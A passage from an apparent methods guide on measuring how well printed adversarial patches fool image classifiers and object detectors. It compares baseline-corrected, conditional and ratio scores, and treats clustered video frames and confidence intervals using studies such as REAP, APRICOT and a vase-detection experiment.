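Two of the other problems remain. Because the formula compares a patch with no patch, the gain includes the effect of covering part of the object. The gain also has a ceiling. If the detector misses a distant sign in 40% of clean views, the gain at that distance can't exceed 60 points. When attack gain falls with distance, the cause may therefore be a weaker patch, a weaker detector or both, and readers also need ASR_benign to tell which.

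*AdvScene* reports attack gain for hiding attacks and for untargeted attacks, which count any wrong label as a success, because difficult views can cause both kinds of failure without a patch. For targeted attacks, it reports the plain attack success rate, probably because ordinary mistakes seldom produce the label the attacker wants. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 labels gets 30% of the clean views wrong. If its errors were spread evenly over the 999 wrong labels, it would give the attacker's label in only 0.03% of views, and subtracting that would barely change the score.

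Models tend to confuse similar things, so their errors are not spread evenly across labels. If a fifth of the same classifier's errors went to the attacker's label, the baseline would be 6%. A high baseline is most likely when the attacker chooses a label close to the true one. For example, in the attack by Shapira and colleagues that caused cars to be labelled as buses, even a patch of random colours succeeded 3.7% of the time. An evaluator can measure the baseline by counting how often the attacker's label appears in the clean views, and should subtract that rate if it is more than negligible.

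## Conditional rates and ratios

Subtracting the baseline gives a score that can't exceed the baseline, so a weak detector can make a strong patch look weak. Two other approaches avoid that ceiling: a conditional rate, which counts only the cases the model gets right without the attack, and a ratio, which divides the result under attack by the result without it. On the vase data, the best patch is well ahead of the second best under one approach and practically tied with it under the other.

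### The destruction rate

Kurakin and colleagues wanted to know how many successful attacks would survive printing and photography. Some of their altered images had never fooled the classifier, and the classifier mislabelled others even before the alteration. Neither kind could answer the question, so the team left both out of its destruction rate:

d = Σ C(X) × (1 − C(X_adv)) × C(T(X_adv)) / Σ C(X) × (1 − C(X_adv))

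X is a clean image, X_adv is its altered version, and T(X_adv) is a photograph of a printed copy of X_adv. C is 1 if the classifier gives the right label and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator counts the attacks that worked on the digital files, and the numerator counts how many of those failed after printing and photographing. A high destruction rate is bad for the attacker.

The team tested each attack method in two ways, with 102 images each time. In the average case, they chose the images at random. In the prefiltered case, they chose only images for which the attack had already worked digitally and the classifier's confidence was at least 80%. A real attacker could run the same check before printing an image.

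The table shows some of the results. The number after each method is the most that any pixel value could change, on a scale from 0 to 255. The fast method changes the image in one step, while the other two take many small steps. The least-likely-class method targets the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability.

| Method | Destruction rate, average case | Destruction rate, prefiltered | Clean photos mislabelled, prefiltered | Altered photos mislabelled, prefiltered |
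|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 18.2% | 94.9% |
| Fast, 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 11.1% | 50.5% |
| Basic iterative, 16 | 40.4% | 60.0% | 6.7% | 40.0% |
| Least likely class, 16 | 72.2% | 87.5% | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Least likely class, 2 | 82.1% | 93.1% | 7.8% | 6.9% |

Prefiltering helped the fast method but hurt the other two, which Kurakin and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that the many-step methods reach high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel changes, which photographing the image destroys.

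The destruction rate requires the classifier to label the clean digital image correctly, but not a photograph of it. In the last row, only 6.9% of the attacks survived photography, and the classifier also mislabelled 7.8% of the clean photographs, so errors caused by photography alone could account for every survivor. Such errors make little difference in the first row, because the attack must have worked on at least 94% of the images whose clean photographs the classifier labelled correctly.

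### Matching the clean view

In their 2017 road-sign study, Eykholt and colleagues applied the condition to the photograph instead:

ASR = Σ 1[f(A(c_dg)) = y* and f(c_dg) = y] / Σ 1[f(c_dg) = y]

The classifier is f, and c_dg is a photograph of the clean sign from distance d and angle g. A(c_dg) is a photograph of the altered sign from the same position, y is the true label, and y* is the label the attacker wants. The expression 1[...] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. For an attack that succeeds with any wrong label, the first condition becomes f(A(c_dg)) ≠ y.

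Suppose a classifier mislabels the clean sign at 3 of 15 positions and the altered sign at 9, including those 3. The plain success rate is 9/15, or 60%. The conditional rate counts only the 12 positions where the classifier labels the clean sign correctly, so it is 6/12, or 50%.

The condition made little or no difference in the study, because the first classifier never misread the clean sign and the second correctly classified 99.4% of the team's 181 stop-sign photographs.

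*REAP* (2022) uses the same kind of rate for detectors. It digitally adds patches to street photographs of real signs, so the clean and patched views match exactly. It also reports how many signs the detector missed with and without a patch, which shows what the conditional rate leaves out. The training data for the "hardened" detectors in this table included patched images. The small patch is 10 inches square, and the large one is two 10-by-20-inch rectangles.

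| Detector and patch | Missed, no patch | Missed, with patch | Conditional success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, small | 20.2% | 50.5% | 39.2% |
| Hardened Faster R-CNN, small | 17.4% | 18.7% | 5.1% |
| Hardened DINO, large | 6.1% | 5.1% | 4.3% |

In the last row, the detector missed fewer signs with the patch than without it, yet the attack has a positive success rate. The patch hid some signs that the detector had found without it, but it also made the detector find a larger number that it had missed. The conditional rate counts only the first group. *REAP* suggests that this detector had overfitted to some of the patches it was trained on.

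The condition also has to apply to each object. The practical attack success rate by Cao and colleagues excludes an image only if the detector finds nobody in it, so a person the detector missed from the start can still count as hidden.

### Ratios from aerial video

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tried to hide cars from a detector that looks down on them. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They put printed patches on the roofs of three cars or laid printed strips on the ground around them. At each site they also filmed without patches, and they compared the videos using two ratios:

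- Objectness score ratio (OSR) = average objectness with the patch / average objectness without it
- Normalised detection rate (NDR) = share of frames with a detection with the patch / share without it

For the NDR, a frame has a detection if the car's objectness is at or above a chosen threshold. An NDR of 1 means the patch had no effect, and lower values mean a stronger attack. Subtracting the NDR from 1 gives the share of baseline detections that the patch removed.

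Neither ratio requires matching frames. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) still uses the OSR because small changes in viewpoint, light and position make exact pairs hard to obtain from the air. But the videos with and without patches have to show similar conditions. For the side street, Du and colleagues had 4,699 frames with patches and only 526 without. The baseline for all the results from that street therefore comes from 21 seconds of video at 25 frames a second.

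| Site | Car | Patch | Light and motion | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | Grey | Roof | Sun, still | 0.251 |
| Side street | Grey | Strips | Sun, still | 0.429 |
| Side street | White | Roof | Sun, still | 0.285 |
| Side street | White | Roof | Shade, still | 0.197 |
| Side street | White | Strips | Sun, still | 0.748 |
| Car park | Grey | Roof | Sun, still | 0.509 |
| Car park | White | Roof | Sun, still | 0.746 |
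| Car park | Blue | Roof | Shade, still | 0.208 |

For moving cars with roof patches, the ratios were 0.343 (grey) and 0.286 (white). The patches therefore lowered average objectness by 25% to 80%, although the paper's text gives the upper end as 85%. In the car park, the blue car had lower objectness than the others even without a patch. Dividing by each car's baseline corrects for that, but the blue car was also the only one in shade, so its low ratio may be partly due to the light.

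Du and colleagues did not print a blank patch as a control. In a digital test on car-park images, a random roof patch lowered objectness by an average of 51%. The printed adversarial patches lowered it by 49% on the grey car and 25% on the white one. Digital and printed results aren't strictly comparable, but these results give little evidence that the adversarial pattern lowered objectness more than a random one would have.

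The OSR also doesn't show whether the detector stopped detecting the car. If average objectness is 0.9 without a patch, an OSR of 0.746 leaves the average at 0.67, well above a threshold of 0.5, while an OSR of 0.208 lowers it to 0.19. The NDR measures lost detections directly but depends on the threshold, so Du and colleagues plotted it over a range of thresholds.

Scores based on objectness and on detection can rank patches differently. In digital tests, Woo and Lee compared patches computed with and without simulated weather. The patches computed without it lowered objectness more in all three placements, and Woo and Lee concluded that simulating weather doesn't help. But the patches computed with it lowered the detector's average precision more in all three, so by that measure simulating weather helped the attacker. On car roofs, for example, patches computed without simulated weather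 lowered objectness by 72.6% and average precision from 56.2 to 6.0, while those computed with it lowered objectness by 53.8% and average precision to 4.1.

### The vase patches scored three ways

For each scene in the vase experiment, let b be the detection rate without a patch and p the rate with one. These are the three scores, with each sum running over all 20 scenes:

- Difference score = Σ (b − p) / 20
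- Conditional rate = Σ b(1 − p) / Σ b
- Share of baseline detections removed = Σ (b − p) / Σ b

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero recorded the vase with and without each patch in separate runs, so frames in one run cannot be matched to frames in the other. The conditional formula therefore assumes that frames within a scene are independent. The share removed is 1 minus the NDR. The OSR cannot be calculated from the published table, which gives the detector's confidence only for frames in which it found the vase.

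| Patch | Difference score | Conditional rate | Share of baseline detections removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite (CxO) | 0.536 | 0.745 | 0.690 |
| ImageNet (CxO) | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.546 |
| White paper | 0.241 | 0.539 | 0.310 |
| ImageNet (O) | 0.135 | 0.410 | 0.173 |

The order is the same in every column, but Composite (CxO) leads ImageNet (CxO) by only 0.011 on the conditional rate, compared with 0.112 on the difference score and 0.144 on the share removed. Counting the double boxes once would raise ImageNet (CxO) to 0.469 in the first column and 0.604 in the third, which still leaves clear gaps.

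Most of the lead of 1,120 detections comes from the two scenes at 1 inch under the LED bulb, where the detector never found the bare vase. It made 1,412 detections there with ImageNet (CxO) and 421 with Composite (CxO), a difference of 991. The conditional rate gives both scenes a weight of zero because b is zero, and the patches perform almost equally in the other 18 scenes.

The independence assumption doesn't affect this result much. The conditional rate would range from 0.744 to 0.748 for Composite (CxO) and from 0.728 to 0.742 for ImageNet (CxO) between the least and most favourable ways of matching the frames. Composite (CxO) is higher in every case, by 0.002 to 0.020.

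The three scores are easier to compare if we separate the detections that a patch removes from those it adds. Under the same assumption, these are the estimates, starting from 7,766 baseline detections:

| Patch | Removed | Added | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite (CxO) | 5,788 | 429 | 5,359 |
| ImageNet (CxO) | 5,702 | 1,463 | 4,239 |
| White paper | 4,186 | 1,779 | 2,407 |
| ImageNet (O) | 3,185 | 1,838 | 1,347 |

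Dividing the "removed" column by 7,766 gives the conditional rate. Dividing the net reduction by 7,766 gives the share of baseline detections removed, and dividing it by the 10,000 frames gives the difference score. The two CxO patches remove almost the same number of detections, but ImageNet (CxO) adds far more, though 455 of its additions are second boxes on a vase the detector had already found.

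### Weaknesses of conditional rates

A conditional rate leaves out every case in which a patch helps the detector. For example, white paper scores 0.539 even though it made the vase detectable in nearly every frame at 1 inch.

Conditioning can also leave few cases. At 1 inch, the conditional rate is computed from 364 baseline detections out of 2,000 frames. All 364 detections come from a single halogen run of 500 frames, counted once for each placement.

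Without matched views, b cancels out of the formula within a single scene and leaves 1 − p, the plain frequency count. The baseline therefore only changes how much weight each scene gets. In the earlier example of room A, the conditional rate is also 80%, and a useless patch would still score 30%.

Over the 20 vase scenes, a patch that did nothing would have a conditional rate of about 0.08, because the detector found the bare vase only some of the time in several halogen scenes. An evaluator can estimate this floor by filming a second run without a patch and scoring it as if it were an attack.

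### Weaknesses of ratios and differences

Ratios become unstable when the baseline is low. Suppose the detector finds an object in 10 of 500 frames without a patch and in 5 of 500 with one. The NDR is 0.5, which suggests a strong attack. If a second baseline run gave only 4 detections, the NDR would be 1.25, and the patch would seem to help the detector. The ratio is undefined when the baseline has no detections, as at 1 inch under the LED bulb.

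The score also depends on the order of averaging. For the table above, we added up the detections before dividing. If we instead average the share removed in each scene, we have to drop the two scenes with no baseline detections. Composite (CxO) then scores 0.78 and ImageNet (CxO) 0.76, compared with 0.69 and 0.55 in the table.

Researchers who test insecticides face a similar problem, because some mosquitoes die without any insecticide. They correct for this with Abbott's formula, (test mortality − control mortality) / (100 − control mortality) × 100, where mortality is in percent. If we count a missed vase as a dead mosquito, the formula gives the percentage of baseline detections removed. *Insecticide resistance status of malaria vectors in the malaria endemic states* applies the formula when control mortality is between 5% and 20%, and discards the test when control mortality is higher.

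Applying the same cutoff to the vase data would remove all four scenes at 1 inch and the two halogen scenes at 15 inches. These are the scores for the remaining 14:

| Patch | Difference score | Conditional rate | Share of baseline detections removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite (CxO) | 0.690 | 0.710 | 0.709 |
| ImageNet (CxO) | 0.673 | 0.698 | 0.692 |
| White paper | 0.489 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| ImageNet (O) | 0.345 | 0.383 | 0.355 |

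When the baseline is high in every scene, the choice of formula makes little difference. But the cutoff discards the close-up scenes in which white paper and the CxO patterns had very different effects. The 20% figure is also arbitrary for an object detector. The halogen scenes at 5 inches only just pass, since the detector missed the bare vase in 19.2% of frames.

The difference score is stable at low baselines, but its ceiling is why Composite (CxO) scored only 0.26 at distances of 1 and 15 inches, compared with 0.82 at 10 and 20 inches. The conditional rates for the same pairs are much closer, at 0.75 and 0.82. The share removed is 0.54 for the first pair, between the other two scores, and 0.82 for the second.

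### Choosing a score

The difference score is the best choice for estimating how many detections a patch would prevent in a particular set of scenes. It excludes misses that would have happened without the patch and accounts for scenes in which the patch causes a detection.

A conditional rate better measures how often a patch defeats a detector that otherwise works. It is most useful when the evaluator can match each patched view to a clean one, for example by photographing both from marked positions. If the video is unmatched, the evaluator should also report the rate for a second run without the patch.

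A ratio suits comparisons between cars, cameras or detectors that have different baselines, as long as none of the baselines is low. The NDR is better for measuring lost detections, while the OSR can show a weakening before any detections are lost. An evaluator can use the destruction rate to find out how much of a digital attack survives printing, but should leave out images that the classifier gets wrong in a clean photograph.

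## How certain the number is

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero published their four overall scores without margins of error. Each score is based on 10,000 frames, but those frames show only 20 still scenes, with 500 frames of each. Frames of the same still scene are not independent trials, so chance can affect the scores more than it would with 10,000 independent trials.

### Clusters of frames

In a vase scene, the lamp, camera, patch and vase stay put, so the frames differ by little more than camera noise. If the patch hides the vase in the first frame, it will probably hide it in the other 499, which is why most of the detection counts are close to 0 or 500.

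Statisticians call such data clustered, meaning that the observations fall into groups whose members resemble one another because they share something. Here, each scene is a cluster of frames. Medical researchers have the same problem when they survey patients from a limited number of clinics. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* (Littenberg and MacLean, 2006) describes the extreme case, in which everyone in a cluster is identical and measuring more than one person adds no information.

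The intra-class correlation (ICC) measures how alike the members of a cluster are:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between clusters and σ_w² is the variance within them. An ICC of 0 means frames from the same scene are no more alike than frames from different scenes, and an ICC of 1 means every frame in a scene gives the same result.

The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average. For clusters of m observations each, it is

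design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, points out that the (m − 1)ρ term grows with cluster size, so ignoring clusters does the most harm when they are large. In an example from *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* (Nugent and Kleinman, 2021), an ICC of only 0.01 raises the standard error by 4% with 10 observations per cluster, but more than triples it with 1,000.

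### One patch worked through

Composite (CxO) hid the vase in 75.9% of frames. If the frames were independent, the standard error of that rate would be √(0.759 × 0.241 / 10,000), or about 0.0043, and the 95% confidence interval would be 75.1% to 76.8%.

We can instead treat each scene as one unit by calculating its hiding rate and measuring how much the 20 rates vary. Their standard deviation is 0.389, so the standard error of their average is 0.389/√20, or about 0.087. This standard error is 20 times larger than the earlier one, and the interval widens to 58% to 94%.

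The ratio of the two variances gives a design effect of about 415, so the 10,000 frames provide about as much information as 24 independent trials. The ICC is (415 − 1)/(500 − 1), or 0.83. For comparison, Littenberg and MacLean found a median ICC of 0.0185 across 112 measurements of clinic patients.

People who evaluate language models make the same mistake when they treat several questions about one passage of text as independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error on one reading test. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for calculating confidence intervals, reports that most evaluations still come without error bars.

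### Intervals for the vase scores

The same method works for the difference score. Each score is the average of 20 differences, one per scene, so its standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √20. The 95% interval extends 2.09 standard errors either way, where 2.09 comes from the t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of scenes.

| Patch | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
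|---|---|---|---|
| Composite (CxO) | 0.536 | 0.111 | 0.30 to 0.77 |
| ImageNet (CxO), as published | 0.424 | 0.168 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| ImageNet (CxO), double boxes counted once | 0.469 | 0.138 | 0.18 to 0.76 |
| White paper | 0.241 | 0.153 | −0.08 to 0.56 |
| ImageNet (O) | 0.135 | 0.145 | −0.17 to 0.44 |

These intervals are approximate. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) warns that this use of the t distribution can be unreliable when the clusters are few or very different from one another. In Nugent and Kleinman's simulations, however, a t-test on cluster averages had a false-positive rate close to the intended 5%, even with 10 clusters. But their simulated data followed a bell curve, while the vase results are concentrated at the extremes.

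### Comparing two patches

The intervals for the two CxO patches overlap almost completely. Because both patches were tested in the same 20 scenes, a paired analysis is a better way to compare them than checking for overlap. It subtracts one patch's result from the other's in each scene, then calculates the standard error of the 20 differences. Miller recommends this method for comparing two models on the same questions because it removes the variation from some questions being harder for both models.

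The two published scores differ by 0.112. Because the scores are paired, the standard error of that difference is 0.079. It would be 0.20 if they came from separate experiments.

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite (CxO) − ImageNet (CxO), as published | 0.112 | 0.079 | −0.05 to 0.28 |
| Composite (CxO) − ImageNet (CxO), double boxes counted once | 0.067 | 0.061 | −0.06 to 0.19 |
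| Composite (CxO) − white paper | 0.295 | 0.099 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
| ImageNet (CxO), double boxes counted once − white paper | 0.229 | 0.086 | 0.05 to 0.41 |
| ImageNet (O) − white paper | −0.106 | 0.060 | −0.23 to 0.02 |

The experiment gives fairly good evidence that both CxO patches do more than cover part of the vase, but it doesn't settle which patch is better. The odd result that ImageNet (O) does worse than blank paper could be due to chance.

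Miller also gives a formula for the number of units needed to detect a difference δ. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the formula reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. For the published lead of 0.112, s is 0.354 and n is about 78 scenes, nearly four times as many as in the experiment. With the double boxes counted once, the smaller lead would take more than 130.

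### What the intervals assume

The intervals assume the 20 scenes are independent random draws from a larger population. But Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero chose the scenes deliberately, and every scene shares its distance, bulb or placement with others.

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the right standard error depends on how the data were drawn from the population of interest, and that the data alone can't determine it. One justification for adjusting for clustering is that the population contains clusters missing from the sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on all questions of that kind.

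If we only consider these 20 scenes exactly as they stood, the standard error of Composite (CxO)'s hiding rate is about 0.002. This is smaller than the 0.0043 from treating all the frames as one random sample, because the choice of scenes no longer adds any uncertainty. But almost all readers will want to know how the patch would do in other scenes. They need the wider interval, and even then the 20 chosen scenes may not represent others.

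The shared conditions are a further problem, because the key assumption in MacKinnon and colleagues' guide is that clusters are independent of one another. Each patch stayed in place under both bulbs, so a slightly crooked one would have affected two scenes. Results at the same distance also tend to be similar. The interval for Composite (CxO)'s score depends heavily on what we count as one independent trial:

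| Independent unit | Number of units | 95% interval for the score of 0.536 |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 10,000 | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Scene | 20 | 0.30 to 0.77 |
| Mounting of the patch | 10 | 0.24 to 0.83 |
| Distance | 5 | 0.08 to 1.00 |

The interval in the last row is probably too wide for an average over 1 to 20 inches, since the five distances are spread evenly over that range and a random draw of five might not be. The interval in the first row is far too narrow for any claim about other scenes. The 20-scene interval is a reasonable compromise, but it applies only to scenes much like these, with the same vase, camera and detector.

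### The paper's own statistics

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero used a bootstrap to calculate some intervals when they compared the two placements. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and records how much the result varies. They describe the intervals as "68% (roughly two standard deviations)". In a normal distribution, about 68% of values fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% fall within two, so either the percentage or the description is wrong.

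The difference affects their conclusion. They report that only the two CxO patches had intervals that excluded zero, and take this as a sign that both had some effect at both placements. For ImageNet (CxO) at the right-hand placement, a t interval based on the ten scenes runs from about 0.14 to 0.54 at the 68% level, but from −0.09 to 0.77 at the 95% level. A 68% interval would exclude zero for a useless patch almost a third of the time, so it is weak evidence of an effect.

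Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero don't say whether they resampled frames or scenes. They probably didn't resample frames, because that would have made the intervals for all four patches narrow enough to exclude zero.

They also concluded that performance was "likely equal regardless of target location" because the intervals for the placements overlapped, but overlapping intervals can't show that performance is equal. Composite (CxO) scored 0.09 higher at the centre, and a paired 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.31 to 0.49, so the data are compatible with no difference or with a large one in either direction.

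They then ran one-way analyses of variance and reported that none of the scores differed significantly from zero, with p-values of 0.323 for Composite (CxO), 0.219 for ImageNet (CxO), 0.969 for ImageNet (O) and 0.595 for white paper. That test compares the averages of several groups with one another. If the groups were the two placements, as the context suggests, a high p-value means only that the placements gave similar averages. A patch that scored exactly 0.5 at both placements would show no placement effect, even though it had a large effect on the detector.

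The paper doesn't report the degrees of freedom or what counted as an observation, so readers can't check its p-values. Comparing the placements with ten scene scores in each group gives p-values between about 0.6 and 0.9, which don't match the published ones. Testing the 20 scene scores against zero gives p ≈ 0.0001 for Composite (CxO) and 0.02 for ImageNet (CxO), so the paper's final test understates the evidence for these two patches.

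### When there are only 15 photographs

Other studies have too few observations to give a precise success rate. In one experiment from their 2017 road-sign study, Eykholt and colleagues altered the arrow on a right-turn sign to make a classifier read it as a stop sign. This worked at 11 of 15 camera positions, which they report as 73.33%. The 95% interval is about 48% to 89%, which is too wide to justify two decimal places.

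That interval uses the Wilson formula, which suits small samples. For a success rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when every trial succeeds, because its standard error is then zero. *Position* (2025) argues against using this kind of interval for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

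| Result | Reported rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Right-turn sign read as a stop sign | 11 of 15 (73%) | 48% to 89% |
| Right-turn sign read as any wrong sign | 15 of 15 (100%) | 80% to 100% |
| An attack that worked on every drive past a commercial car | 3 of 3 (100%) | 44% to 100% |

Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the formula assumes independent trials. Five of the 15 positions were at the same distance, and all of them showed the same printed sign.

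A success rate measured on video can rest on an equally small sample. The 87.5% success rate for the abstract-art stickers in a drive-by test comes from two consecutive recordings. Another drive would have added real information, but sampling more frames from the same recordings would add little.

### More scenes before more frames

If an evaluator films n scenes with K frames each, the variance of the average is

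(σ_b² + σ_w²/K) / n

This is Miller's result for asking a model the same question K times. Extra frames reduce only the second term, while extra scenes reduce both. For Composite (CxO)'s hiding rate, σ_b² is about 0.151 and σ_w² about 0.039, which gives these standard errors:

| Scenes | Frames per scene | Total frames | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.098 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.088 |
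| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.087 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.087 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 0.044 |

One frame from each scene would have been almost as informative about the overall rate as all 500. About ten frames per scene are still useful because they show whether a scene gives steady or mixed results. Beyond that, an evaluator should spend the time on new scenes.

The evaluator should rebuild a few scenes from scratch, using the written measurements, and film them again. A slight change of placement sometimes made Composite (CxO) fail, and a small error in setting up might do the same. One set-up per scene is enough if the results barely change, but each scene needs several if they change a lot.

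Reprints matter for the same reason. A badly printed patch would do worse in all 20 scenes without making the interval any wider. Testing two or three prints of each patch would reveal a large printing problem.

Supporting a claim about a method of making patches requires testing several patches made with it. The vase experiment had only one patch of each kind, so it can't show that the CxO objective generally works better than lowering objectness alone. The ImageNet (O) patch may have been worse than is typical for its method.

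### Choosing an analysis

For an average such as the difference score, the paired t interval on scene results is enough. A scene-level bootstrap is more useful for conditional rates and ratios, which have no simple formula like this. The evaluator draws 20 scenes at random with replacement, keeping each scene's results together (the baseline and every patch), and recalculates the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores gives the interval. With only 20 scenes, this interval tends to be slightly too narrow.

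Mixed-effects logistic regression can use all the frames without pretending they are independent. For patch k in scene i, with detection probability p_ik, a suitable model is

log(p_ik / (1 − p_ik)) = α + β_k + s_i + r_ik

Here α sets the overall level, β_k is the average effect of the patch, s_i is how easy the vase is to detect in that scene, and r_ik is how much the patch's effect in that scene differs from its average effect. The model treats s_i and r_ik as random draws from normal distributions. Leaving out r_ik would bring back the original mistake of treating 500 frames from one run as 500 independent tests of the patch.

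Keller and colleagues recommend models of this kind for AI evaluations. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, these models can give narrower intervals than simple averages but rest on more assumptions. The vase data would fit those assumptions poorly, because the detector never found the vase in 10 of Composite (CxO)'s 20 scenes and the log-odds of a zero rate are minus infinity. The estimates would therefore depend heavily on the assumed normal distributions. With so few scenes, the paired interval is easier to check and probably safer.

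## Testing more conditions than can be photographed

Telling the two best vase patches apart would take at least 78 scenes, and adding angles and weather could raise that to thousands. Few evaluators can film that many, so researchers generate some of the images by computer. They paste patches into existing photographs, build scenes in a driving simulator, or reconstruct a real place and move a virtual camera through it. The results are useful only if the simulated patch succeeds and fails in the same conditions as a printed one.

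### From screen to paper

Printed patches are often much weaker than digital tests suggest. For *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, the team computed patches for five objects, including a car, a stop sign and a cup. They pasted each patch into a picture of its object, then printed it on a professional press that costs about $35,000 and attached it to the object itself. The camera was half a metre away. These are the detectors' average confidences in the objects:

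| Detector | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The patches lost more than three quarters of their effect on confidence when printed. For YOLOv3, the remaining effect came entirely from the cup. The model's confidence in the cup fell from 0.97 to 0.58 with the printed patch, while its confidence in the other four objects changed by 0.06 or less and rose for the potted plant. The team used two existing attacks with default settings, so a patch designed more carefully for printing might lose less of its effect.

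An earlier outdoor test went worse. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes patches computed against detectors trained on aerial and satellite pictures. In a digital test, the larger patch cut one detector's mean average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random patch of the same size left it at 0.71. The researchers then put 4-foot-square prints on the roof of a Jeep, laid others on the ground, and filmed from a drone over the California desert, mostly at 400 feet. In 22 video sequences, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

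The prints did cause false detections in close-up phone photographs, and a patch pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked, so Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the change of scale caused the failure. Each pixel in one set of satellite pictures covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a 160-pixel patch would be 48 metres wide, about 40 times the width of the print. Even in a digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. They computed nearly all their patches without Expectation over Transformation, so the failure is weaker evidence about patches designed to survive a change of view, although adding random resizing did not help.

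Digital simulation seems to reproduce changes of angle better than changes of light. Schack and colleagues rotated their main patch both physically and digitally, and it tolerated about the same angles in both tests. But when they varied the brightness, the digital patch kept working over the whole range they tried, including levels at which the printed one had stopped working in a brighter room.

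### Collections of real photographs

The surest way to avoid these problems is to photograph printed patches and share the pictures. The APRICOT collection by Braunegg and colleagues contains 1,011 phone photographs of 60 printed patches. Twenty volunteers each photographed three patches in at least five public places. Other researchers can run any detector on the pictures, but they can't use them to test a new patch. The collection also has no photographs of the same scenes without the patches. The team suggests using pictures from COCO, a standard image collection, when a study needs clean images.

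The volunteers' choices determined which conditions the collection covers. The patch fills less than a tenth of the picture in 947 of the photographs, and annotators judged only 15 to show it at an angle of more than 45 degrees, so any result for steep angles is very uncertain. For example, the patches made for Faster R-CNN fooled it most often at steep angles, but that 78% success rate comes from nine photographs.

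Braunegg and colleagues also pasted the patches into ordinary pictures and applied the same rule for success. The patches fooled Faster R-CNN in 77% of the digital images and 38% of the photographs. Part of that gap comes from size, because the digital patches filled 5% to 25% of the image and the photographed ones generally filled about 2%. Among patches made for Faster R-CNN that filled less than a tenth of the picture, the success rate for any false label fell from 80% digitally to 41% in print, but the rate for the intended label rose from 7% to 15%.

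*REAP* uses real photographs but adds the patches by computer, so researchers can test new patches. It covers 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photographs. For each sign, it provides a perspective transformation, which gives the patch the sign's tilt and scale, and a lighting adjustment. The lighting adjustment changes each pixel value P of the patch to αP + β, where β is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign and α is the 80th percentile minus the 20th.

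The team compared this with a simpler test of the kind common in earlier papers, in which a computer puts the patch on a standard picture of a sign and pastes the sign at a random place in a photograph. These are the conditional success rates for a 10-inch-square patch:

| Detector | Simple test | Real signs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
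| Hardened Faster R-CNN | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| Hardened YOLOF | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| Hardened DINO | 22.6% | 0.1% |

The simple test made Faster R-CNN and the hardened YOLOF look equally vulnerable, but on real signs the attack succeeded three times as often against Faster R-CNN as against YOLOF. Each detector missed nearly the same share of clean signs in both tests, so the baseline doesn't explain the difference. The two tests' results for individual types of sign were also poorly related, so a tester can't correct the simple test by subtracting a fixed amount. Lighting was an important part of the difference. Without the lighting adjustment, the attack's success rate rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 points for Faster R-CNN. Changes to the geometry mattered less.

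Rankings of defences can change too. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that PAD did well in digital tests but fell behind many other defences when the patch was printed. PAD tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the picture.

The patches in *REAP* are computed images. To check their realism, *REAP* photographed 44 signs with and without a printed patch, then compared the corner positions and pixel values of the printed and computed patches. The comparison suggests that the computed patches look realistic, but it doesn't establish that a detector would react to them as it would to printed ones. *REAP* also can't show how an attack changes as a car approaches, because the camera position in each photograph is fixed.

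### Driving simulators

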